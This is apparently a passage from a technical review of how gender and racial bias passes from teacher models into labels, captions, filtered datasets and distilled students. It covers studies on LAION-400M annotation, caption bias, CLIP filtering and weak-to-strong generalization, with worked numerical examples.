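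Newer models make few mistakes about gender when it is plainly visible, but they can still do badly on a closely related task. In *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) had six models caption photographs that each showed one person, and the error rates for men and women differed by at most 1.7 points. The same models did much worse when they had to choose between "his" and "her" in phrases such as "the doctor and his/her patient". MiniCPM's error rate was 45 points higher for women than for men, and Phi-3.5's was 36 points higher for men.

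Developers can also introduce a bias through the prompt. Many of them include a few captioned sample images before the photograph they want labelled. On one pronoun test, MiniCPM's error rate was 27.5 points higher for women than for men. When Xiang and colleagues gave it eight examples that all showed women, its error rate became 27.2 points higher for men. The effect on captions was smaller but mostly in the same direction, and standard measures of caption quality hardly changed. Picking examples that resembled the photograph didn't help, because the pool of examples contained twice as many men as women.

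Safety training has made such biases harder to measure. Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, found that GPT-5 refused 49% to 97% of the prompts in four older tests, depending on the test. These prompts included questions such as which of two people is more intelligent. So they attached a photograph as if it showed the user and asked for a story about an imaginary person. The photograph affected the stories from all 20 models they tested, with more mechanics for male users and more nurses for female ones. On a scale where 0 means no difference between men and women, GPT-5 scored 14.5 and the open models 21 to 48. Developers who label hundreds of millions of images tend to use small open models because they are cheap to run.

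### When the picture leaves gender open

Photographs that don't reveal a person's gender are common. *BioPro* (2025) reports that annotators marked 3,410 of COCO's images of everyday scenes "unsure gender" and 10,780 as clearly male or female, so about 24% of these images were marked unsure.

In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) tested four open models with more than 800 generated pictures of faceless or hidden figures in 15 occupations. When asked to describe what the person was doing, three of the models almost always wrote "the person". The fourth, LLaVA, sometimes chose a gender, nearly always male. The researchers then asked each model to guess "male" or "female" in one word.

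| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | "Male" answers, lowest to highest of four models |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 100% |
| Pilot | 7% | 58–88% |
| Florist | 66% | 82–88% |
| Librarian | 85% | 52–78% |
| Nurse | 87% | 33–58% |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 88–97% |
| Babysitter | 93% | 72–97% |
| Preschool teacher | 97% | 40–73% |

The models mostly defaulted to "male", and all four did so more often for hairdressers than for pilots, contrary to the stereotype that hairdressers are women. A labelling prompt that offers only "man" and "woman" forces the same guess. Adding a "cannot tell" option is an easy remedy, and judging by the neutral descriptions, most of these models would use it.

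Marin-Llobet and colleagues also examined the intermediate numbers that the models compute before answering. For each patch of the picture, at each layer, they converted these numbers into the same form as the model's text embeddings and found the 20 nearest words in a balanced list of male and female terms. They scored the patch by averaging over those words, counting each male word as −1 and each female word as +1. The male signal grew from the early layers to the late ones, while the female signal peaked past the middle and weakened before the output. For babysitters, the patch scores leaned female, although most answers were "male".

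This score is only a rough guide, since it correlated at 0.52 with a conventional classifier trained on the models' internal numbers. But if it is broadly right, a student that reuses the teacher's features and one that trains on the teacher's answers would learn different associations from the same picture, much as they would from Vo and colleagues' pictures of animals edited to have extra legs.

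### Labelling 200 million people by vote

The largest published example of automated labels for people is a study of LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million web images with their alt-text, the description that a website attaches to an image. Developers have trained many CLIP models on it. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, wanted to know how much of the bias in such models comes from the data, so they had to establish who appears in the images. They did it in four steps:

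1. A detector, YOLO11, drew boxes around people. They set its confidence threshold low, at 0.25, because they cared most about finding everyone. After they dropped boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, 199.9 million remained.
2. Three vision-language models (InternVL3-2B, Phi-3.5-Vision and LLaVA-1.6-7B) labelled 3 million of the boxes "female", "male", "mixed" for a box with both, or "unclear". The prompt told the models to name a gender only if they were sure.
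3. The researchers kept the boxes on which all three models agreed and drew 25,000 for each label. They made an exception for "mixed", which LLaVA hardly ever used. There they put a fourth model in LLaVA's place, and about a quarter of the images had the support of only two models out of three.
4. They trained a small classifier, built on a CLIP-like model called SigLIP, on 80% of these 100,000 images. It then labelled all 199.9 million boxes.

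The classifier agreed with the vote on 97.2% of the held-out images. It agreed with human labels 95% of the time on the Phase dataset and 90% of the time on FACET. Girrbach and colleagues attribute the lower agreement on FACET to mistakes in its labels. Several other models disagreed with those labels at similar rates, 10% to 13%, and some of the labels seemed wrong when the researchers looked at examples. Their explanation is plausible, but the other models' disagreement is weak evidence for it, because models that share a mistake would also disagree with people on the same images. New annotators who see neither set of labels could settle the question.

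Two people then labelled 648 of the images. Whenever both they and the classifier assigned a gender, they agreed. They disagreed when the people chose "unclear" or "mixed" and the classifier assigned a gender, sometimes based on clothing when most of the body was out of sight. So the classifier had learned to infer gender from clothing, even though 25,000 of its training images were labelled "unclear".

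For race and ethnicity, the researchers built a second classifier in a similar way, with seven groups and "unclear". They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The classifier scored 0.638 against the human annotators, who scored 0.654 against each other. If all eight answers were equally common, chance agreement would be 12.5%, and these scores would correspond to raw agreement of about 68% and 70%. The classifier therefore agrees with the annotators almost as often as they agree with each other. Nobody can measure its accuracy very precisely, though, because the annotators it should match disagree on nearly a third of the images by this estimate.

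### Errors that survive a vote

A vote among several models removes most of the mistakes that they make independently. If three models each give the wrong yes-or-no label on 10% of images, independently and at random, all three are wrong on 0.1% of images and all three are right on 72.9%, so only about 0.14% of the unanimous labels are wrong.

Now suppose that all three make the same mistake on 5% of the images and err independently on 5% of the rest. Each model's error rate is still about 10%, but 5.8% of the unanimous labels are wrong, because the vote keeps every shared mistake and discards many correct labels.

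The hairdresser pictures show how often models can make the same mistake. If Qwen2-VL, LLaVA and InternVL, three of the models in Marin-Llobet and colleagues' table, had voted on those pictures, at least three quarters would have received a unanimous "male" label and at most 3% a unanimous "female" one. Girrbach and colleagues avoided the most serious of these errors by offering "unclear" as an option. They also chose models with different language components and training data, though models trained on the web still share much of their training data.

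The vote also removes ambiguous people from the training set. The three models disagreed on roughly 800,000 of the 3 million boxes. According to the researchers, the male and female labels differed mainly because the models had different thresholds for "unclear". None of these boxes could enter the test set, and only the exceptions for "mixed" could enter the training set. The 97.2% figure therefore covers only people on whom the three models agreed, while the classifier had to label everyone in the full dataset.

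This selection removed a much larger share of boxes for some groups than for others. To find candidates for the race classifier, the researchers searched the alt-text for countries and related terms, took a million boxes per group, and kept those for which all three models gave the label the search term suggested. They kept 33.5% of the boxes for "Black" but only 2.7% for "Latino", or 26,809 boxes, nearly all of which went into the final set of 25,000. The classifier then correctly identified 91% of the Latino people in its test set, compared with 86% of the East Asian people. But the test set includes only the few people for whom all three models' labels matched the alt-text, so its Latino people are probably those who look most typical of the images the models label "Latino". Among the images that people checked, "Latino" was one of the labels with the most disagreement.

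### Perceived and self-reported identity

None of these labels records how the people in the pictures identify themselves. Girrbach and colleagues call them perceived gender and perceived race, and warn against using them to draw conclusions about individuals. Human annotators labeling a stranger's photograph also record a perception, so high agreement with them shows that a model has learned how people judge appearances, but can't show that its labels are true of the people pictured.

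The participants in Hazirbas and colleagues' videos had stated their own gender, so the study could report a separate figure for non-binary people, to whom one version of CLIP gave harmful labels 39.8% of the time. Labelling gender with a model would have hidden that group, because current models almost never use the non-binary category. Girrbach and colleagues left the category out for this reason. In FACET, human annotators marked fewer than 1% of people as non-binary.

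Whether a developer needs data on people's appearance or their self-reports depends on what is being tested. A detector's output depends on how people look, so perceived or measured appearance, such as skin tone, is the right basis for testing whether it misses some of them. A system that refers to people as "he" or "she" can be wrong about someone even if every annotator would have made the same guess, and only self-reports reveal that error.

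### From captions to the bias of a model

With their labels in place, Girrbach and colleagues could compare the bias in LAION-400M with the bias in models trained on it. They took more than 2,000 words for social roles and other descriptions of people, such as "sailor" or "homeowner". For each word they found the images with that word in the alt-text that showed only women or only men, and computed the share that showed women. That share is the dataset's bias for the word. For CLIP, they measured whether the word's embedding lies closer to images of women or of men:

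d(word) = (average similarity to images of women − average similarity to images of men) / standard deviation of all the similarities

Researchers used Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on a related, larger collection, to generate 100 pictures for each word, and counted the women in them.

Girrbach and colleagues found that a linear fit on the dataset's gender bias predicted 57% to 71% of the variation in CLIP's bias between words, depending on the comparison images, and about 64% for Stable Diffusion, which they summarise as 60% to 70%. This doesn't show that the data cause that share of the bias, because nobody retrained a model on rebalanced data to see whether its bias changed. The results for race were inconclusive because too few words appeared often enough with people who weren't white. The labelling models could also have influenced the fit, since InternVL3-2B was used both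 to vote on the training labels and to classify the gender of the generated people. Even so, the relationship is strong across thousands of words, so CLIP probably learns much of its gender bias from how often each word appears with men or women.

Labels and captions written by a teacher model change those counts. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 photographs of florists, of whom 400 are visibly women, 300 are visibly men and 300 could be either. If the captions call the last 300 "a person", women make up 57% of the florists with a stated gender. If a captioning model instead calls 85% of those 300 men, a typical rate in the forced guesses above, and the rest women, the share of women drops to 44.5%. A student model trained on these captions would associate florists with men, although most of the florists whose gender was visible were women.

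### What machine-written captions add and leave out

Alt-text from the web is often useless, so developers now have models rewrite it into longer captions that mention more of what is in the picture. In *From Descriptive Richness to Bias*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2024) compared three sets of such captions with the short ones that people had written for the same COCO images. They then trained the same captioning model, BLIP, on each set, with the model trained on human captions as the control. In each pair of numbers below, the first describes the captions and the second describes the student, meaning the model trained on them. All the numbers are percentages except caption length.

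| Source of captions | Length in tokens | Objects mentioned | Wrong gender | Gap in mentions between men and women | Captions with an absent object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11 | 43 | 0 → 3.1 | 7.0 → 7.8 | 0 → 4.7 |
| CapsFusion | 17 | 45 | 1.4 → 4.2 | 7.6 → 8.8 | 3.5 → 7.2 |
| FuseCap | 40 | 59 | 3.2 → 4.8 | 9.9 → 16.3 | 9.2 → 13.2 |
| ShareGPT4V | 166 | 62 | 2.5 → 3.4 | 24.9 → 30.5 | 20.7 → 21.5 |

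The gap in mentions measures omissions. For each kind of object, the researchers compared how often captions mention it when it appears with a man and with a woman, then averaged the differences. Captions written by people mentioned handbags about equally often for men and women. ShareGPT4V's captions, written by GPT-4 Vision, mentioned them much more often for men, so they left out women's handbags more often. Another ShareGPT4V caption, for a picture of a girl eating at a table, mentions a man on a couch, who isn't in the picture, and suggests that the scene is a family meal.

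Hirota and colleagues report that students trained on machine captions amplified gender bias by 30.9% on average. However, the control student named the wrong gender in 3.1% of captions even though its training captions had no such errors, so most of the ShareGPT4V student's 3.4% probably comes from BLIP itself. The evidence of inheritance is clearer for the gap in mentions, which rose by less than one point in the control student and by about six points in the students trained on ShareGPT4V and FuseCap. Those two students inherited the gap and amplified it. The ShareGPT4V student also largely inherited its invented objects, at 21.5% against 4.7% for the control student.

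The captioning models in that study date from 2023 and 2024, and Xiang and colleagues found that current ones rarely get a visible gender wrong. Biased associations are harder to rule out. Girrbach and colleagues had a newer model, InternVL3-8B, describe every person in LAION-400M and told it to stick to objective details. Words related to crime appeared in only 0.1% to 0.3% of the descriptions, but nearly three times as often for men as for women, and twice as often for people labelled Middle Eastern as for people labelled White. Some of this reflects the images, many of which show armed conflict. Crime words also appear in the web's own alt-text for people who look Middle Eastern about three times as often as expected from their numbers. The researchers found it hard to separate what the model added from what was already in the data.

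Some developers also use captions to train models that never output text. *TextTeacher* (2026) describes one such method and warns that bias in the captions could pass into the student model's visual features, where it would be hard to find.

### Whose images pass the filter

A teacher model can shape a dataset without writing any labels if its scores are used to filter the images. The usual method computes the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of an image and its alt-text, and discards pairs below a threshold. LAION-400M used a threshold of 0.3. DataComp, a benchmark for dataset design, includes a standard version of this filter that keeps the 30% of pairs with the highest similarity.

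In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) ran this filter on 12.8 million of DataComp's pairs and checked which ones passed. Text that mentioned gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people passed less often than text with other identity terms. English text passed 48% of the time, compared with 30% overall, and data from websites in non-Western countries mostly passed less often than data from Western ones.

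To measure gender, the researchers ran Amazon's face analysis on a sample of the images and found about 11,000 with a single face. These showed 42.1% more men than women before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards. The share of women fell from about 41% to 38%, because images of men passed the filter about 3.8 percentage points more often. That is a modest change from one filter, but datasets often go through several. Pass rates also varied by age, with images of older women and younger men passing least often. The filter did not always work against smaller groups. When the researchers grouped faces by their CLIP embeddings, the images nearest to Black reference faces passed most often and those nearest to Asian reference faces passed least often.

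Hong and colleagues caution that some groups may appear more on websites that write good alt-text, in which case even an unbiased filter would keep more of their images. They also used a model to assign the group labels, so some labels will be wrong. Whatever the cause, anyone who trains on the filtered data gets fewer examples of some groups than the web contained.

*Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* (2026) notes earlier findings that CLIP scores may also reward gendered language even when it is inappropriate. A developer who generates several captions for a picture and keeps the highest-scoring one could then end up with "a man at a desk" when the picture supports only "a person at a desk".

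There is some evidence that filtering affects the finished models. In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) tested 131 CLIP models for associations between groups and pleasant or unpleasant things, using a measure much like d above. The training dataset predicted bias best, while the model's size and design had no significant effect. Models trained on data that a neural network had filtered scored highest, 0.61 above those trained on CC12M, the reference dataset. Models trained on other dataset families scored 0.31 to 0.40 above the CC12M models.

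The average combines tests about people with tests about flowers and insects, and a model that links flowers more strongly with pleasantness isn't unfair to anyone. Better models scored higher on the flower test, so part of the 0.61 may reflect model quality. The relationship was different for gender, where better models tended to link men more strongly with pleasant things. Bias in an embedding also doesn't translate directly into biased decisions. A later section covers whether that bias persists when developers adapt CLIP to a new task.

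### When a machine labeller is fairer

In one study, chest X-ray classifiers trained on a large language model's labels had smaller gaps in false positive rates between groups than classifiers trained on labels from the usual rule-based program. Hospitals have too many X-rays to label by hand, but each comes with a radiologist's written report. Dataset makers have traditionally extracted labels from these reports with a program called CheXpert. In *Foundation Models Fail to Close Fairness Gaps in Medical AI*, Khosravi, Khosravi and colleagues trained image classifiers on 243,331 X-rays, once with CheXpert's labels and once with labels that a language model had extracted from the same reports.

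With CheXpert's labels, the gap between Black and White patients was 7.1 points for a conventional classifier, and 8.5 and 6.6 points for two classifiers built on large medical models. With the language model's labels, the gaps fell by roughly a fifth, to 5.4, 6.8 and 5.4 points. The gap between women and men fell by 26% on average, and the gap between the youngest and oldest adults fell by 35% to 46%. The researchers had not expected these reductions. They attribute them to the language model's labels being more accurate and more consistent.

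Other work supports the first half of that explanation. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two experts checked 120 images from the same collection. At least one disagreed with the public label on 71 images, and in 61 cases the radiologist's report supported the expert. Many errors came from misread context or negation, as when a program finds the word "pneumonia" in a sentence that rules it out. Language models handle such sentences far better than rule-based programs do.

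It is less clear why better labels would help some groups more than others. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) found that radiologists' uncertainty didn't affect any group more than others in another large X-ray dataset, and concluded that noisy labels were probably not a major cause of group gaps. But radiologists' uncertainty is different from a program's misreading of their reports, which could still be more common for some groups, for example if older patients have longer reports with more conditions to rule out. Khosravi and colleagues also don't state which labels they tested against. If the test labels changed along with the training labels, some of the improvement may come from more accurate measurement rather than a fairer classifier.

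The X-ray labeller only had to read what a doctor had already written after examining the image, and it replaced a crude program rather than a careful person. A model guessing the gender of a hairdresser has neither advantage. Where both conditions hold, a machine labeller has a good chance of being fairer than what it replaces.

Labels can become more accurate overall while the gap in error rates between groups widens. Suppose the robot company's old labels miss 10% of adults and 10% of children, and labels from a new teacher model miss 1% of adults and 5% of children. Both groups are missed less often, and if they are equal in size, the overall miss rate falls from 10% to 3%. But children are now five times as likely as adults to be missed. The company can detect this change only by comparing both sets of labels with reference labels, separately for each group. A later section gives the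 number of reference labels needed.

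## Why students keep systematic errors and lose random ones

A student learns from all of a teacher's labels together, so the pattern of the teacher's mistakes matters as much as their number. Suppose a hospital wants a model that sorts staff photographs into doctors and nurses. The training set has equal numbers of female doctors, male doctors, female nurses and male nurses. Teacher A flips 20% of the labels at random. Teacher B labels 60% of the female doctors and 5% of the male doctors as nurses and makes no other mistakes, so it mislabels 16.25% of the photographs overall, fewer than Teacher A.

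The hospital trains one student on each set of labels. Each student can identify gender and occupation from a photograph, but the photograph contains no information about whether its label is wrong, so the best the student can do is predict the most common label for each of the four groups.

| Group | Wrong labels from A | A's student wrong | Wrong labels from B | B's student wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
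| Female doctors | 20% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Male doctors | 20% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Female nurses | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Male nurses | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All photographs | 20% | 0% | 16.25% | 25% |

Teacher A's student makes no mistakes, while Teacher B's student labels every female doctor a nurse and so gets a quarter of all the photographs wrong. A hospital that chose the teacher with the lower error rate would get the worse student.

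### The majority rule

Let e be the share of wrong labels in a group. A student that gives the whole group the true label disagrees with a share e of the labels, and one that gives the whole group the other label disagrees with 1 − e. Training favours the option with less disagreement, so the student corrects all of the group's errors when e is below one half and gets the whole group wrong when e is above one half. The same rule explains why the cyclists in an earlier section disappeared when only 30 in 100 had a box.

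Under this rule, the student's total error stays below double the teacher's. If a group makes up a share w of the data and a fraction e of its labels are wrong, with e above one half, the group adds w · e to the teacher's error and w to the student's, which is less than twice as much. The gap in error rates between groups has no such limit. If a teacher mislabels 49% of one group and 51% of another, the gap is 2 points in the labels but 100 points in the student, which gets the first group entirely right and the second entirely wrong.

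All this depends on what the student can distinguish. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, point out that a teacher model is usually deterministic, so it always gives the same input the same label, right or wrong. Teacher B, for example, might mislabel female doctors exactly when no stethoscope is visible. A student that can recognise stethoscopes would then learn the wrong label for female doctors without one and the right label for those with one. It would mislabel 60% of female doctors, just as the teacher does, neither correcting nor amplifying the error. In practice, then, an error is random if the student can't learn what triggers it.

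### Soft labels, more classes, fewer images and smaller students

With soft labels, the teacher's confidence also affects what the student learns. A student trained with cross-entropy on images it can't tell apart learns the average of the teacher's probabilities for them. Suppose Teacher B gives "doctor" a probability of 0.45 for the 60% of female doctors it gets wrong and 0.90 for the rest. The average is 0.63, so the student labels all of them doctors. With hard labels, the average would be 0.40, and the student would label none of them doctors.

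Soft labels can also make the student worse. If a teacher is wrong on 40% of a group and very sure of it, giving the right answer a probability of 0.02, and is right but hesitant on the other 60%, giving it 0.60, the right answer's average probability is 0.37. The student then learns the wrong answer, although hard labels would have taught it the right one. This is a concern with the larger CLIP models that Hazirbas and colleagues tested, which were more confident in their harmful labels than the smaller ones were.

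With more than two classes, errors spread across several wrong classes do less harm than errors concentrated in one, because the student learns the most common label. If the right label for a group is "doctor", and 40% of its labels are "doctor", 35% "nurse" and 25% "pharmacist", the student still learns "doctor", even though 60% of the labels are wrong. If the split is instead 40% "doctor", 45% "nurse" and 15% "pharmacist", the student learns "nurse".

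The majority rule also requires many images of each kind, because with only a few, random errors can form a majority by chance. The table shows how often the wrong label gets a majority among n images of one kind, if each label is wrong independently with the stated probability.

| Images of the kind | 20% wrong (Teacher A) | 60% wrong (Teacher B, female doctors) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 60% |
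| 5 | 5.8% | 68% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 85% |
| 101 | almost never | 98% |

With more data, the student averages out Teacher A's random errors but becomes almost certain to learn Teacher B's systematic ones. Random errors still harm the student when data are limited. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) proves that in linear regression, random noise in a teacher's answers raises each student's expected error against the truth and makes separately trained students disagree in proportion to the variance of the noise. Rare groups are the most vulnerable to these errors because they have the fewest images to average over.

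A student may also be too small to separate the groups. If it recognises occupation but not gender, it treats all doctors alike. Teacher B mislabels 32.5% of doctors overall, so the student labels every doctor correctly and loses the bias. But if 90% of the doctors in the training set were women, 54.5% of the doctors' labels would be wrong, and the student would label every doctor a nurse, including the men. A developer can't predict from arithmetic alone which of these a real student will do. The next section covers the measured losses for particular classes and groups.

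### When imitation succeeds and the task fails

Developers usually follow a distillation run by watching the student's disagreement with its teacher, and a systematic error doesn't show up in that number. Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, prove this for a simple mathematical model with three parties: the true task, a teacher and a student, each a small neural network. The true answer depends partly on a factor that the teacher cannot represent, and a single number, δ, sets how much that factor matters. They compare two errors:

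imitation error = ½ · average of (teacher − student)²

true error = ½ · average of (truth − student)²

Raising δ doesn't change the imitation error at any point in training, but it steadily increases the true error. The unchanged imitation error follows almost directly from the set-up, since the missing factor never enters the teacher's answers and so can't affect a student that learns only from them. The rise in true error shows that the damage grows with the complexity of the true task.

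Hara and Hino contrast this with earlier models in which the teacher's flaws were random. A student in those models could end up closer to the truth than its teacher if the learning rate was suitable. Averaging can't correct the teacher's answers when they all leave out the same factor.

They propose the true error minus the imitation error as a diagnostic. A large positive difference suggests that the teacher is the source of the error. If both errors are high and the difference is small, the student is probably too small, and a better teacher won't help. The same comparison works for the hospital, using shares of photographs instead of squared errors. Teacher B's student disagrees with its teacher on 11.25% of photographs and is wrong on 25%, a difference of +13.75 points. Teacher A's student disagrees with its teacher on 20% and is wrong on none, a difference of −20 points. A developer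 who saw only the disagreement with the teacher would think that Teacher B's student was better. The diagnostic requires reference labels to compute the true error.

### Why close copying preserves a group gap

A student that copies its teacher closely must have nearly the same gap between groups. In *Model-to-Data Distillation for Graph Neural Networks*, Lina and Silva (2026) prove a bound on how much the two gaps can differ. The paper is about networks that learn from linked records, such as social-media connections, but the proof doesn't depend on the links, so it applies equally to images.

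Let s be the student's output for a photograph and t the teacher's, each either a probability of "doctor" or simply 1 for doctor and 0 for nurse. Write s_W and s_M for the student's averages over women and men, and t_W and t_M for the teacher's. The demographic parity difference is |s_W − s_M| for the student and |t_W − t_M| for the teacher. Adding and subtracting the teacher's averages gives

s_W − s_M = (s_W − t_W) + (t_W − t_M) + (t_M − s_M)

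The size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes of its parts, so the student's gap exceeds the teacher's by at most |s_W − t_W| + |s_M − t_M|. Swapping student and teacher gives the same limit in the other direction. The difference between two averages is also no larger than the average difference between the individual outputs. Together, these steps give

|student's gap − teacher's gap| ≤ (average of |s − t| over women) + (average of |s − t| over men)

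Teacher B labels 20% of women and 47.5% of men as doctors, a gap of 27.5 points. Its student labels no women and 50% of men as doctors, a gap of 50 points. The two models' labels differ for 20% of women and 2.5% of men, so the bound allows their gaps to differ by up to 22.5 points, which is exactly the difference here. If the labels had differed for only 1% of each group, the student's gap would have been between 25.5 and 29.5 points, so a student that copies its teacher closely can't amplify or correct the gap by much.

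The same steps work for recall if the averages cover only actual doctors. They also apply to a fair teacher, the case Lina and Silva studied. Their method alters the training data so that simple student models trained on it behave like a more complex teacher. In one test, on data from 403 basketball players, the models predicted whether a player earned more than the median salary, and the teacher was designed to treat players of different nationalities alike. Altering the data raised one student's agreement with this teacher from 87.2% to 94.1%, and the gaps between nationalities shrank for most of the students they tried.

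Developers can easily read too much into the bound. Distillation losses are usually reported as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, and a small divergence still allows a large change in the gap. Lina and Silva use Pinsker's inequality to convert the divergence into a limit on the average difference in a group, which is at most √(divergence / 2). A divergence of 0.02 in each group therefore allows a difference of 0.1 per group, or a change of 20 points in the gap. Developers must also average the difference within each group. If women made up 5% of the photographs, a student could agree with its teacher on 98% of all photographs and still disagree on 40% of the photographs of women.

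Students may also agree less with their teachers on unfamiliar data. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) examined teachers trained with methods that reduce bias. Their students generally agreed with them on data like the training set but often diverged widely on other data, and some students were more biased than their teachers. Agreement was higher when student and teacher were closer in size. A hospital that measures agreement on its training photographs therefore can't assume that the bound will be as tight in a new clinic.

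### Clustered predictions and true labels

The parity bound concerns averages over groups. Kang and colleagues proved a similar bound for individual predictions (see the earlier section). Under that bound, a student inherits its teacher's clusters of class probabilities. They call this clustering "structured prediction bias."

Mixing true labels into the student's targets moves each cluster towards the truth. It also tightens the cluster, because images with the same true label all have the same value mixed in. Both effects grow as α, the weight on the teacher, gets smaller. If Teacher B's predictions for female doctors cluster around a probability of 0.2 for "doctor", the student's typical answer changes from "nurse" to "doctor" once α falls below 0.625.

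This protection is weaker than the proof implies when few images have true labels. The proof assumes the student closely matches the mixed target for every image, but training supplies only the teacher's part of that target for an unlabelled image. The student must infer the rest from similar labelled images. If none of the labelled photographs show female doctors, true labels for other people may do little to reduce the student's errors on female doctors.

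Kang and colleagues see the clusters mostly as useful, because they contain general knowledge about which classes resemble each other. Their method, PCoreSet, asks people to label the images whose predicted probabilities are furthest from those of the images already labelled, where the teacher's guidance covers least. They tested it on ten datasets with CLIP as the teacher and 16 rounds of labelling. When the images to label were chosen at random, adding the teacher raised students' accuracy from 63.1% to 76.3%. Accuracy rose to 77.4% when PCoreSet chose the images instead. On average, these students overtook the teacher after the first round. PCoreSet did slightly worse than some other ways of choosing images in the first two rounds. Kang and colleagues attribute this to having too few true labels to correct the teacher's mistakes.

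### When students outperform their teachers

Students can also overtake a teacher without any true labels. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization when the student is the stronger model, meaning that it is larger or has better pretraining. The teacher's labels tell such a student which task to do, and its own pretraining supplies much of the skill. Lang and colleagues give conditions under which the student must correct some of the teacher's mistakes:

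- The teacher is wrong on fewer than half of the examples in each class.
- Wrongly labelled examples have many correctly labelled neighbours, a property called expansion. Neighbours are examples that mean nearly the same thing, such as two paraphrases of a sentence.
- The student is robust, so it usually gives neighbours the same answer.
- The student fits the teacher's labels well overall, but cannot fit the mistakes without making new errors elsewhere.

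The reasoning is that a robust student can't copy a wrong label without also giving the wrong answer to that example's correctly labelled neighbours. Copying many mistakes would therefore cost it more agreement than it gained. For one class, the main bound is

true error ≤ d + e · (1 − 3c/2) + u · 2e / (1 − 2e)

Here e is the teacher's error rate, d the share of its labels that the student disagrees with, u the share of examples on which the student isn't robust, and c the strength of the expansion. Without expansion, the student's error is only guaranteed to be at most d + e. If a teacher is wrong on 10% of examples and a fully robust student (u = 0) disagrees with 8% of its labels, that limit is 18%. With c = 0.8, the bound is 6%, so the student must be more accurate than its teacher.

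Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews. Their teacher was a crude rule that called a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if it was the other way round, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a simple classifier on top of a pretrained language model. These are its worst results from five training runs:

| Reviews | Measured expansion | Teacher's error | Upper bound on student's error | Student's error |
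|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the teacher's mistakes on negative reviews but, on balance, none on positive ones. The teacher was wrong on fewer than half of the positive reviews, so the simple majority rule would have predicted full correction there too. Real examples don't fall into a few uniform groups, and expansion measures how thoroughly the right and wrong labels are mixed. The student also did far better than guessing on reviews the teacher had left unlabelled, with error rates of 16% and 29%. This is encouraging for image classifiers trained after a confidence threshold has removed some images, but it doesn't carry over to ordinary detector training, which treats a removed box as background.

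A group can fail these conditions even when its class seems to pass. Teacher B mislabels 32.5% of doctors, which is well below half. But suppose that photographs are neighbours only if they show people of the same gender. Male doctors make up 70% of the correctly labelled doctors, and the only mislabelled doctors among their neighbours are also men, who make up 8% of the mislabelled doctors. The expansion is then at most 0.08/0.70, or about 0.11, so the correction that the theory guarantees is close to zero. Developers would miss this problem if they checked error rates only by class.

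*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) uses the same bound to justify a method that lowers the teacher's error rate while keeping the mix of training examples similar. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) shows that this mix matters a great deal when the teacher has learned a bias. In its model, a weak teacher learns from labelled data that includes a minority group, then labels data for the student in which that group's share may differ. If the two shares are equal, the student is guaranteed to beat its teacher once it gets enough labels, but if they differ, it can do worse than the teacher however many labels it gets.

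The formula is simplest when the two models represent the groups in unrelated ways. The error due to imbalance is then proportional to

- (test share − teacher's share)² for the teacher
- (student's share − teacher's share)² for the student

with the same multiplier for both. Say the minority is 40% of the teacher's training data, 10% of the student's and 50% of the test data. The squares are 0.01 and 0.09, so imbalance costs the student nine times as much as the teacher. If the groups look different enough, this outweighs everything the student gains from its better pretraining.

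Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in real image classifiers built on pretrained models, including CLIP. Their four datasets paired each class with a misleading cue, such as water backgrounds for water birds. When the teacher and student learned from data with the same imbalance, the student beat the teacher on all four datasets. The student's advantage shrank when they balanced its photographs but left the teacher unchanged, because a balanced set contains more photographs from the minority group, which a biased teacher tends to mislabel. If the hospital collected more photographs of female doctors and had Teacher B label them, most of the new labels would be wrong.

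They also tested a remedy that needs no group labels. After the usual training, they retrained the student only on the photographs it was most confident about, using a loss that penalizes disagreement with a label less severely. This raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. Accuracy on the worst-off group rose by 21% relative to its previous level on the bird dataset, and by 4% and 8% on two others. When the student's photographs were balanced, much of the benefit seems to have come from dropping minority photographs with unreliable labels. Dropping them is a reasonable way to limit the damage, but it doesn't replace correct labels for the people in them.

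The optimistic results all depend on a student that already has some knowledge the teacher lacks. When a robot company compresses a large model into a small detector, the small model usually has less knowledge than the large one. It may still smooth out random mistakes, but it has less independent knowledge to correct systematic ones.

### Using the teacher to estimate the student's errors

Yamamoto and Wainwright propose a different use for a biased teacher. In *Residual-as-Teacher* (Yamamoto and Wainwright, 2026), the teacher never supplies the answers that the student should copy. It estimates how far the student's answers are from the truth. The method needs examples with true labels, called source data, and unlabelled examples of the kind that the student will meet in use, called target data. It repeats four steps:

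1. Run the student on the source data and compute its residuals, meaning its predictions minus the true labels.
2. Refit the teacher so that it predicts these residuals from the inputs.
3. Apply the refitted teacher to the target data to estimate the student's error on each example.
4. Subtract a multiple of the estimated errors from the student's predictions, and train the student towards the corrected values.

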